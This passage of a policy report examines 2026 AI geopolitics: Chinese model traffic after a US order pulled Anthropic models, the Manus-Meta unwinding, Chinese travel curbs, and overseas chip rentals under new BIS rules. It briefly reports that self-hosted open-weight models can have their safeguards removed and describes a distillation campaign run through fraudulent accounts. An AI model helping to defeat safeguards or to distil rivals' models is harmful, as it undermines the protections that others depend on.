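| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 48% |
| November 16–22 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 | 53% |

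Anthropic switched the models off late on Friday, June 12, so the first full week without them began on June 15. Traffic to Chinese models grew only 2% that week, after growing 27% and 30% in the two weeks before (Song). Traffic to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 rose 36%, so some people who lost Fable may have gone back to it.

Over a longer period, traffic to Chinese models still shows no jump after the order. It was 7.9 trillion tokens in the week to May 10, according to Chen's *Global AI model usage rises for a third week*, and grew by 79% over the next four weeks, before the order. After the week of the order, it took six weeks to grow by 79% again. Chinese models' current run of leads over American models also began before the order, in the week ending May 3.

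The American column is erratic because models drop in and out of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped out in the last full week of June, which probably explains most of that week's 26% fall in the American total (Song). In late July, the only American model left in the ranking was from Nvidia. By mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first with 18.2 trillion tokens, more than three times the American total for any week in June.

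Price explains the Chinese growth better than the order does. According to Sinolytics, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25. Customers also react quickly when prices change. In July, Tencent removed the free version of its Hy3 model from OpenRouter, and that version's traffic fell by 85% in a week. The drop of about 10 trillion tokens was five times what all the listed Chinese models gained in the last two weeks of June.

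American companies were also moving to Chinese models. They had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to those models every week since early February, peaking at 46%, according to Quartz (2026). By late July the share was about 60% (eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, 2026). The rise after June could partly reflect the order, since Americans lost Fable too. But American companies have less reason than foreign ones to fear a ban on foreigners, and free offers from Tencent and Nvidia distorted July's traffic.

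OpenRouter's traffic data leaves out customers who buy directly from a lab or through a cloud company, people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and anyone running a model on their own machines. Developers on OpenRouter can change models easily, so if fear of a shutdown were driving customers away, the shift should have shown up there early. But a ministry or a bank might take a year or more to replace a supplier, and would probably do so through a contract that isn't included in OpenRouter's data.

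Tokens are also a poor guide to revenue. About 90% of the traffic to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September was text it had already processed and stored, which costs around 0.6 cents per million tokens to reread. World Journal's *Chinese AI models' overseas use beats the US for a 24th week* put the model's traffic at 41 trillion tokens for one week in October. If the September proportions held, about 37 trillion of those tokens brought in only around $220,000. The newspaper adds that Chinese companies' foreign revenue hasn't grown in line with their traffic. Yicai Global finds their rivals still highly competitive for more valuable work.

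Traffic to the listed American models also grew and, by a rough count, was six times as high in late November as in the first week of June. The order came months into a shift to cheap Chinese models, and there is no clear sign that it sped up the shift. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, says the shift accelerated among companies in May and June, but he attributes this to customers wanting more for their money.

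### The case for withholding a model

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that export controls can work on AI models at all. When a company exports a controlled machine, officials can check its serial number, inspect the building where it is stored and visit later to see who is using it. But someone who uses a model online may have given only an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. An American can also run a prompt and forward the answer to anyone.

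R Street's objection is a good one against a ban that blocks only some users. It is weaker against shutting off a closed model for everyone, as Anthropic did within hours. The government could make a selective ban work better by requiring labs to identify their customers, though customers could still forward the model's answers to people who are blocked. The objection applies fully to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

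The security argument for at least delaying the strongest models is serious, and Graylin and Rosenwasser accept part of it. They agree that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile government or group a real advantage if its safeguards failed. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned on June 22 that models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, in an early version of Mythos and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

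A delay helps if defenders use the time to fix their systems before attackers get an equally strong model. Anthropic was trying to do this with Project Glasswing until the June order took Mythos away from the defenders as well. The security case is therefore much stronger for giving trusted users early access than for what happened on June 12.

### A lead of months

How much time a delay gains depends on how far behind the other developers are. In May, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, then about six months old. AISI tested only hacking and found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Its earlier tests had found open-weight models six to ten months behind.

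Commercial tests from the same period vary more. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a benchmark in which AI agents write spreadsheets, presentations and memos. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the scores as 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale Fable 5 would win about 86% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8 about 63%. But on July 16, five weeks after Fable 5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. One leaderboard is weak evidence that the gap is only five weeks, but it suggests that the lead is much shorter for some kinds of work.

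Suppose an American lab finishes a model with new hacking abilities in January, and foreign labs publish an equally capable one between May and August. An 18-day ban would give defenders at most 18 days to prepare. A ban until May would cover most of the period in which only the American lab has the ability. Under a two-year ban, foreigners would spend well over a year unable to buy the American model but free to download an equally capable one.

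The government could instead hold back every new model for six months. American labs could then never sell foreign customers anything much better than what Chinese labs gave away, and would lose their main selling point abroad. But the measured gaps may understate how long the lead from a big jump would last, since GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos.

Open-weight models also bring the danger back once they catch up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop software that exploits security flaws, and that it refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. It seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) notes that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

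### The labs' own limits, and distillation

American labs were restricting foreign customers before the government ordered one to. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by businesses from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A lab can apply such a rule more easily than a ban on foreign nationals, because business customers usually have ownership records and the lab doesn't need to check each employee's passport.

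One of Anthropic's reasons for the rule was to prevent distillation, but the rule didn't stop it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a simple limit on each account would not have caught many of the fraudulent ones.

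*GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, assumes that Z.ai also distilled its model from Claude. If so, the lab that gained the most publicity from Anthropic's shutdown had used Anthropic's model to help build its own. That would also weaken Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument, because cutting rivals off from American models would slow them down as well as push them to build their own. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation and how much from their own research.

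To slow distillation, a lab has to find and block the accounts doing it, across all its good models and for as long as rivals keep trying. The June order covered two models for 18 days. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was publicly available, so Chinese labs could still get plenty of answers from American models.

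## China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

China has much less power than the United States to cut off an AI company's chips or bank accounts, but it has more power over the company's founders. It used that power in 2026 against Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore and then sold itself to the American company Meta. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks, such as sorting job applications, with little supervision. Meta had owned Manus for about four months when the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and they did. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed case of China using its foreign-investment security review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

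### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, had been building software companies in China since about 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, where engineers built the early version of Manus, dates from April 2022. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023, according to an analysis of the case on the legal site Chambers. Manus therefore had a company in Singapore before it had a product, and its later move there mainly involved relocating people.

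The product launched by invitation only in March 2025 and quickly became popular. Within weeks the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The company was reportedly valued at about $500 million.

That summer Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites reports that the company drastically cut its team in China, kept only core technical staff and stopped serving Chinese customers. Singapore is a common choice for Chinese start-ups that want foreign money. Since January 2025, US rules have also restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies, which gave a start-up with an American backer another reason to leave.

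By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its subscriptions were bringing in more than $100 million a year. On December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but most reports put it at about $2 billion, and estimates went as high as $3 billion. Even the lowest figure was four times Manus's reported valuation in the spring. Meta said Manus would close its remaining operations in China, according to Fortune (2026).

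### The review and the order

China's commerce ministry responded on January 8, 2026, saying it would work with other departments to investigate whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment (Liao, 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*).

In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them there about possible breaches of the foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution", according to Kaur's *China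 bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026).

It is unclear whether this was a formal exit ban. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance, and that the commerce ministry said on April 2 it was not aware of the situation. The distinction may have made little practical difference to the founders, who were still in China when the NDRC made its decision on April 27.

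In a one-sentence decision, the NDRC's office for foreign-investment security review prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to undo it. The decision gave no reasons and did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

Manus and Meta separated their operations and stopped sharing data in May, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. The trade newspaper DigiTimes reported the split on June 12 (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus told its users in August that it would soon be independent again, and on September 1 it announced that it was.

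### Who owns Manus now

Xiao and his co-founders own Manus with a group of mostly Chinese investors. The internet company Tencent was the largest of these investors in September. Manus hasn't published a list of its shareholders, so their exact stakes are unknown.

The Business Times reports that Manus's founders bought the company back from Meta at a valuation of $2 billion, together with Tencent and the Chinese venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, all of which had invested before the sale. Tencent also took over Benchmark's former stake. Regulators wanted a strict return to the original ownership, so they turned away new investors who wanted to join the buyback.

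This restriction did not last. On October 8, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms that focus on China. Its existing backers also took part (Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*). The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, twice what Meta reportedly paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). At that valuation, $500 million would buy about an eighth of the company, so the earlier owners probably kept most of it.

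Manus still has its headquarters in Singapore, and its legal domicile hasn't changed since Meta bought it. The NDRC didn't order it to move back to China. But it no longer has an American lead investor, and it is hiring teams to build products for the Chinese market, which it abandoned in 2025.

### The foreign-investment review

China's rules for reviewing foreign investments date from 2020 and took effect in January 2021. Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) gives a full English translation. Article 2 covers foreign investments made "directly or indirectly" in China, including purchases of shares or assets in Chinese enterprises. Under Article 4, the parties must declare a deal in advance if it affects national security and gives a foreign investor control of a company in certain sectors, including important internet services and "key technologies".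 An investor has control if it owns half the shares, or if it owns fewer but has enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

Officials have 15 working days to decide whether to review a declared deal. An ordinary review can take another 30, and if it raises concerns, a special review can take 60 more, or longer in special circumstances. The parties may not go ahead with the deal in the meantime. If officials prohibit a deal that has already gone through, Article 12 requires the owner to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation before the deal. The parties can't appeal, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes these decisions final.

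When Meta bought Manus, the company was in Singapore, no longer served China, and had moved most of its staff out of the country. The NDRC did not explain why the deal counted as an investment in China. The law firm O'Melveny takes the word "project" as a sign that officials were considering the Chinese business behind the legal entity, rather than the entity alone.

Chambers reconstructs how officials could treat Meta as an "indirect" investor in a Chinese project. Engineers in Beijing did the early research and development, the founders and core team came from China, and Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. The product, technology and team stayed much the same when the company moved. Officials could therefore treat the move and the sale as one process that began in China and ended with an American company in control.

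This argument stretches the text of Article 2, which is about investment in China. Work that engineers did there in the past isn't an enterprise that anyone can buy. The argument would be much stronger if Meta had also acquired the Beijing company or its intellectual property, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. But if a company could avoid the review by moving to Singapore six months before a sale, the review would protect very little, so a government that takes it seriously has good reason to look at where the technology came from.

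Nobody outside the NDRC knows how strong a company's connection to China must be for the NDRC to block its sale to a foreign buyer. A company whose founders studied in Beijing is presumably safe, and one that moved its whole team out of China last summer is not. Many start-ups fall between these two cases, with no published test to apply and no court to ask for a ruling.

The United States has also treated a company registered elsewhere as Chinese. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a parent company in the Cayman Islands, but its main operations are in China, and the United States forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business. But ByteDance had bought an American company and held the data of about 170 million American users, so its connection to the United States was far more obvious. ByteDance was also able to take its case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it unanimously.

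### The export catalogue and TikTok

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. When the commerce ministry announced its investigation in January, it listed these export rules among those it would check. No authority has said publicly that Manus broke them.

The catalogue would have been hard to apply to Manus. According to Chambers, the entry closest to its business, item 96, covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces only if they are specifically designed for Chinese or for minority languages. Manus is a general agent for users worldwide. Any export of its technology had also probably happened by mid-2025, when the team moved to Singapore, so a finding against Manus would have concerned that move rather than Meta's purchase.

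The catalogue had a larger role in the dispute over TikTok. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, the Chinese government added to it technology for recommending content based on data analysis, a description that fits the algorithm that chooses each TikTok user's next video. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell its most valuable technology to an American buyer, which gave China a veto over a sale that the US government was demanding.

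The two governments eventually settled on a licence, so ByteDance did not have to sell TikTok's algorithm. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that they had agreed on a way for the American business to use it, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. American investors control the venture with a majority stake, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture retrains its version of the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's US cloud.

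The catalogue worked as a bargaining tool because ByteDance's engineers and code were still in China and Beijing could name the exact technology it wanted to keep. By December 2025, Manus's engineers and code were no longer in China, and Beijing could not name the exact Manus technology it wanted to keep.

### Why Meta and Manus obeyed

Chinese officials had no direct way to enforce their order in Singapore. They couldn't seize Manus's shares there or send Meta's staff home, and an American court would have had little reason to help them, so they needed Meta, the founders and the investors to cooperate.

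The most obvious pressure to undo the deal was that the founders were in China and couldn't leave. Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while Xiao and Ji were in China, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. But Meta had wanted Manus largely for its people, and it couldn't make much use of a chief executive and a chief scientist who might be stuck in Beijing indefinitely. The founders had an even stronger reason to want a settlement. Both appeared at a Manus product launch in Singapore in September, the month the company announced its independence. The timing suggests that they could travel again once the deal was undone, although no official has confirmed a connection.

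Manus's Chinese investors made the settlement possible. Tencent has nearly all of its business in China, so it could not have defied the NDRC, and it had the money to buy Manus back. If all the earlier investors had been American, Meta would have had to find a buyer that Beijing would accept, at a time when regulators were refusing new investors. The assets Manus still had in China probably mattered less, since it had already closed most of its business there.

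Meta also had a lot of revenue to lose in China. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies such as the shopping app Temu advertise on them heavily to reach foreign customers. Customers in China brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, roughly 11% of its revenue. That is about nine times the reported price of Manus, and it comes in every year. Beijing never publicly threatened this income, and cutting it off would also have hurt Chinese exporters, who would have lost one of their best ways to find buyers abroad. But even a 5% chance of losing one year's revenue from China would have had an expected cost to Meta of about $900 million.

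Meta also lost fairly little money by giving in, because it sold its shares at about the price it had reportedly paid. It mostly lost time and a product. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta chose not to contest the order. China's decision came a few weeks before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing, and The Decoder reported that some observers saw it as a bargaining chip. That might explain the timing, but not why China kept insisting on the order for months afterwards.

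Of these pressures, Beijing's hold on the founders seems the most important, because it would work on almost any buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing could not threaten much income if one of them bought a company like Manus, but it could still summon the founders. This tactic would fail if the founders refused to come, as Xiao and Ji could have done. They may have expected to persuade the NDRC, or worried about relatives and colleagues in China. Neither has publicly explained the decision to go.

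### What nobody could undo

The NDRC wanted everything restored to how it was before the sale, but some changes were permanent. Benchmark, Manus's most important American investor, left with several times the money it had put in. Regulators were strict about keeping new investors out of the buyback, but they let Benchmark leave and may have welcomed its exit.

On August 11, Manus told users that it would delete data some of them had created since December 29, the date the Meta deal was announced. The Indian Express' *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* reports that the company blamed regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions. Affected users had until August 24 to download their data and could restore it from August 25, so it was mainly those who missed the message who lost work.

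Knowledge is harder to return than shares or data. Meta began building Manus's technology into its own chatbots soon after the purchase, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, and the two companies' engineers had worked together for months. Meta could delete the code and cut off access to its systems, but its engineers would still remember how Manus divides up a task, what had gone wrong in earlier versions and which ideas the team had tried and dropped. Meta has since released a personal agent called Muse, and in September Manus released a similar one called Cue. Many AI companies are building personal agents, so the similarity doesn't show that either company copied the other, and the NDRC would find it hard to tell whether Meta had kept anything.

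The order may also have cut Manus off from some of its suppliers. The company doesn't train its own base models. When it launched, its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Manus had adapted. The buyback may have brought Manus under Anthropic's ban on companies with majority-Chinese ownership, depending on shareholdings that Manus hasn't published.

The case is weak evidence about frontier training because Manus builds on other companies' models. Beijing controlled who could own the company and where two of its founders could go, but it didn't have to stop a training run, recover model weights or find a million chips. It would have much more control over a lab like DeepSeek, because the lab's staff, offices and most of its business are in China. But a leak from such a lab would also be much more serious, because a buyer with access to its weights and training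 methods for four months could keep copies that no regulator would find.

### Travel permits and exit bans

China has restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies for years. In 2026 it extended the practice to private AI companies. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May that founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to go abroad. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need permission. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, so the list could include a junior researcher with rare knowledge but not a senior manager.

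By September the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). This makes it harder for someone to leave on a business trip and not come back. Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily linked to Manus, although the sale had made officials more afraid of losing technology and talent.

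Separate rules that took effect on September 15 allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken the rules on technology exports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that such a ban has no stated time limit. The authorities also don't have to tell the person about the ban if that could affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), so an engineer might not find out until they reach the airport.

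The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC thinks the new rules provide a clear legal basis for restrictions like the one on Xiao, Manus's chief executive (CISTEC's *State Council Provisions on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026)). That depends on which part of the rules officials use. Officials questioned Xiao about foreign investment, while the clause on technology requires a breach of export rules, which nobody has publicly accused Manus of. The broader national-security grounds would be easier to apply. China's immigration agency says the rules don't affect ordinary travellers (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026)). That is probably true of tourists, but it gives AI researchers little reassurance.

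### Money and offshore companies

China also tightened its control over investment in both directions. In April the NDRC said it would look much more closely at foreign investment in Chinese AI companies, particularly from the United States. An American fund that wants to invest in a startup like Manus while it is still in Beijing must now expect officials to examine the deal and perhaps refuse it.

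China's new rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1. *An in-depth reading of the State Council's outbound investment rules* (Lan, Wang and Xie, 2026) explains that they cover individuals living in China as well as companies, and that they create a security review for investments abroad. The NDRC's older rules applied to enterprises. Covering individuals matters for start-ups because a founder can set up a Singapore company in their own name and then move the business into it. The new rules give officials a better chance of stopping that transfer at the start instead of undoing a sale years later.

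China's securities regulator has been discouraging a related arrangement called a red chip, in which an offshore parent company owns a Chinese business and sells shares in Hong Kong. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) treats this pressure and the Manus order as two warnings to the same companies. Founders have used offshore parents for decades because foreign investors prefer them. Offshore parents also make a business easier to sell to foreigners, since the buyer can purchase the parent instead of the Chinese company's shares.

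Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the government is not stopping AI companies from going abroad. Manus's situation gives this some support, since the company kept its Singapore headquarters and still sells to customers around the world. Beijing seems to accept a Chinese company earning its money abroad, as long as Americans don't own it.

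### Will founders stay or leave sooner?

Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China and was an early adviser to Alibaba, expects founders to conclude that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Bloomberg suggests instead that engineers who want an international career may have to decide earlier whether to leave China, and that some will go abroad before they have anything Beijing wants to keep.

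Founders who stay can still raise a lot of money. Manus doubled its value within a year of the Meta deal and has named no new American investors. Evoken, the Chinese company behind the design agent Lovart, was raising money in September at a valuation of $3 billion. Investors would not have paid these prices if they thought the Manus order had ruined the prospects of Chinese AI start-ups. Founders who can't sell to American buyers can also still hope to get rich by selling shares in Hong Kong.

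But these companies had already succeeded, and AI valuations rose in many countries in 2026. A student in Beijing who decides to start a company in California won't appear in any list of Chinese start-ups, and nobody has published figures on how many students are doing this. The travel rules came in only in May and the investment rules in July, so even good figures would not show much yet.

Founders have an incentive to leave China early, at least if they want American investors or an American buyer. If a founder does the first research in Singapore or San Francisco, the NDRC has no Beijing company to point to, and the export catalogue wouldn't apply to technology that was never in China. But the founder gives up China's large supply of skilled engineers, who are also cheaper than American ones. Manus used those engineers to build its product before it moved.

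Starting a company abroad also wouldn't protect a Chinese citizen from an exit ban when visiting home. A founder with parents in Wuhan might have to stay away from China for years or take another nationality to avoid that risk.

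## Chinese labs that train on chips in other countries

Manus moved out of China, but other Chinese AI companies have kept their headquarters and staff there and moved only their training abroad. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, so these companies rent the chips in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. In November 2026 the US government tried to stop this, but it gave data centres that already serve Chinese companies until February to get a licence.

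### One training run in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes one of these arrangements. A Chinese company rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the company probably had about 2,400 chips. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, which the engineers loaded onto the servers to train a model.

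The company had tried to make its role less visible. According to a passage from the same article on Slashdot, Nvidia and its suppliers had begun checking more strictly who was using the chips. In late 2024 the data centre asked the Chinese company to work through a Malaysian entity. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. On an earlier trip the engineers had carried all their drives in one bag, but this time they split the drives up to avoid making customs officers suspicious.

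They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. All of it would probably have fit on one of the 60 drives. The company got its model without owning a chip or bringing one into China. The US controls slowed it somewhat and made it travel and set up a shell company.

Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). In November 2026 the country's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

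### Larger clusters

By 2026 Chinese companies were arranging to use far more chips abroad. In March Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani, a Southeast Asian cloud company, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance wanted them for AI research outside China and to serve customers around the world. Aolani would own and run the machines, which the server maker Aivres would supply, according to Tom's Hardware. The machines would cost about $2.5 billion, 25 times as much as all the hardware Aolani was running at the time, and it was unclear who would pay.

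A B200 provides roughly as much compute as 2 to 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would equal 72,000 to 90,000 H100s. ByteDance could get about as much compute from one rental contract as Huawei's whole site in Inner Mongolia provides.

Tencent reportedly gets access to chips through more intermediaries. Datasection, a Japanese company, has about 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, mostly in Japan and Australia. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that almost all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue comes through one Tokyo company, NauNau Japan. Datasection won't name the customer behind NauNau. The Financial Times identified it as Tencent, in a report quoted by Wccftech, and put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion. Japan and Australia were among the 18 allies in the Diffusion Rule's most trusted group, so even a strict cap on chips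 for Malaysia would not have stopped this deal.

Smaller Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, and an Indonesian company ended up operating them. According to Tom's Hardware, lawyers considered the arrangement legal because nobody had sold chips to a company barred from buying them.

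### Buying a chip and renting one

US export law covers items that move or change hands, and BIS had long treated rented computing power, like software used over the internet, as a service outside its rules. A Chinese company therefore needed a US licence to buy a restricted chip, but generally not to use one in another company's data centre.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had already introduced a Senate version, which went to the Banking Committee. The think tank IAPS warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill had not become law when BIS acted in mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the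 new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to start again.

The rules also left some doubt about whether Chinese companies could buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations. So when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could argue that it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

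BIS rejected that reading in guidance posted on May 31, 2026. A spokesperson said the guidance only clarified rules in place since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Reuters described it as an attempt to close a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier (*US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, South China Morning Post). Both descriptions can be right, because rules that are still in force won't stop many sales if exporters believe they are suspended.

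Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime. The claim is hard to check because such purchases would have looked like ordinary trade. According to investingLive (2026), the guidance also let data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had. It didn't affect companies that rented chips.

### The November 2026 rule

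BIS went further in a rule that took effect on November 19 and formally ended the Diffusion Rule. In its announcement, BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the Diffusion Rule. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

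If the servers in the suitcase story held H100s, that training run used about three times the limit, and ByteDance's planned cluster would be roughly 100 times the limit. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a typical average for large training runs, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. So a Chinese company could still do useful work with the compute it can rent below the limit, but it could not train a frontier model at one site.

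It also couldn't legally get around the limit by splitting the work between several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share resources or workloads as one. Working through a customer like NauNau wouldn't avoid the rule either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. If a data centre won't disclose its customers and their owners, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

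The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, but Aolani can't.

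Data centres that already provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Some may already have broken an earlier rule. BIS now says that its 2023 requirement always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises anyone who has broken this requirement to report themselves. This position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on cloud services, and lawyers who told clients that renting was legal have good reason to object.

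### What the rule leaves open

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then acted without one. The part about new shipments seems fairly safe, since BIS has long required licences based on how a buyer will use an item. The rule reaches chips that are already abroad only by treating a data centre in Malaysia as "transferring" a chip when the customer changes but the chip stays in its rack, which is harder to justify. But a challenge would be difficult, because most decisions under ECRA are exempt from the usual court review.

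The rule may still allow renting to Chinese companies. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it could approve many of them or almost none. Data centres inside the United States also appear to be outside the new control, because their chips are never exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Johor might therefore be able to rent them in Virginia.

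Systems that only recommend products, services or content to users are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could perhaps use this exemption for TikTok's video feed. But the same chips can train a chatbot, and a supplier in California would find it hard to tell which they were being used for.

Congress may add to these rules within weeks. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, though neither chamber had passed the final package by early December. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls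 in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. If those provisions survive, they could give BIS some of the legal support it lacks.

### How much compute gets through

Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until November, but smuggling restricted chips into China was always illegal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, but this figure is very rough, with the top of the range more than five times the bottom.

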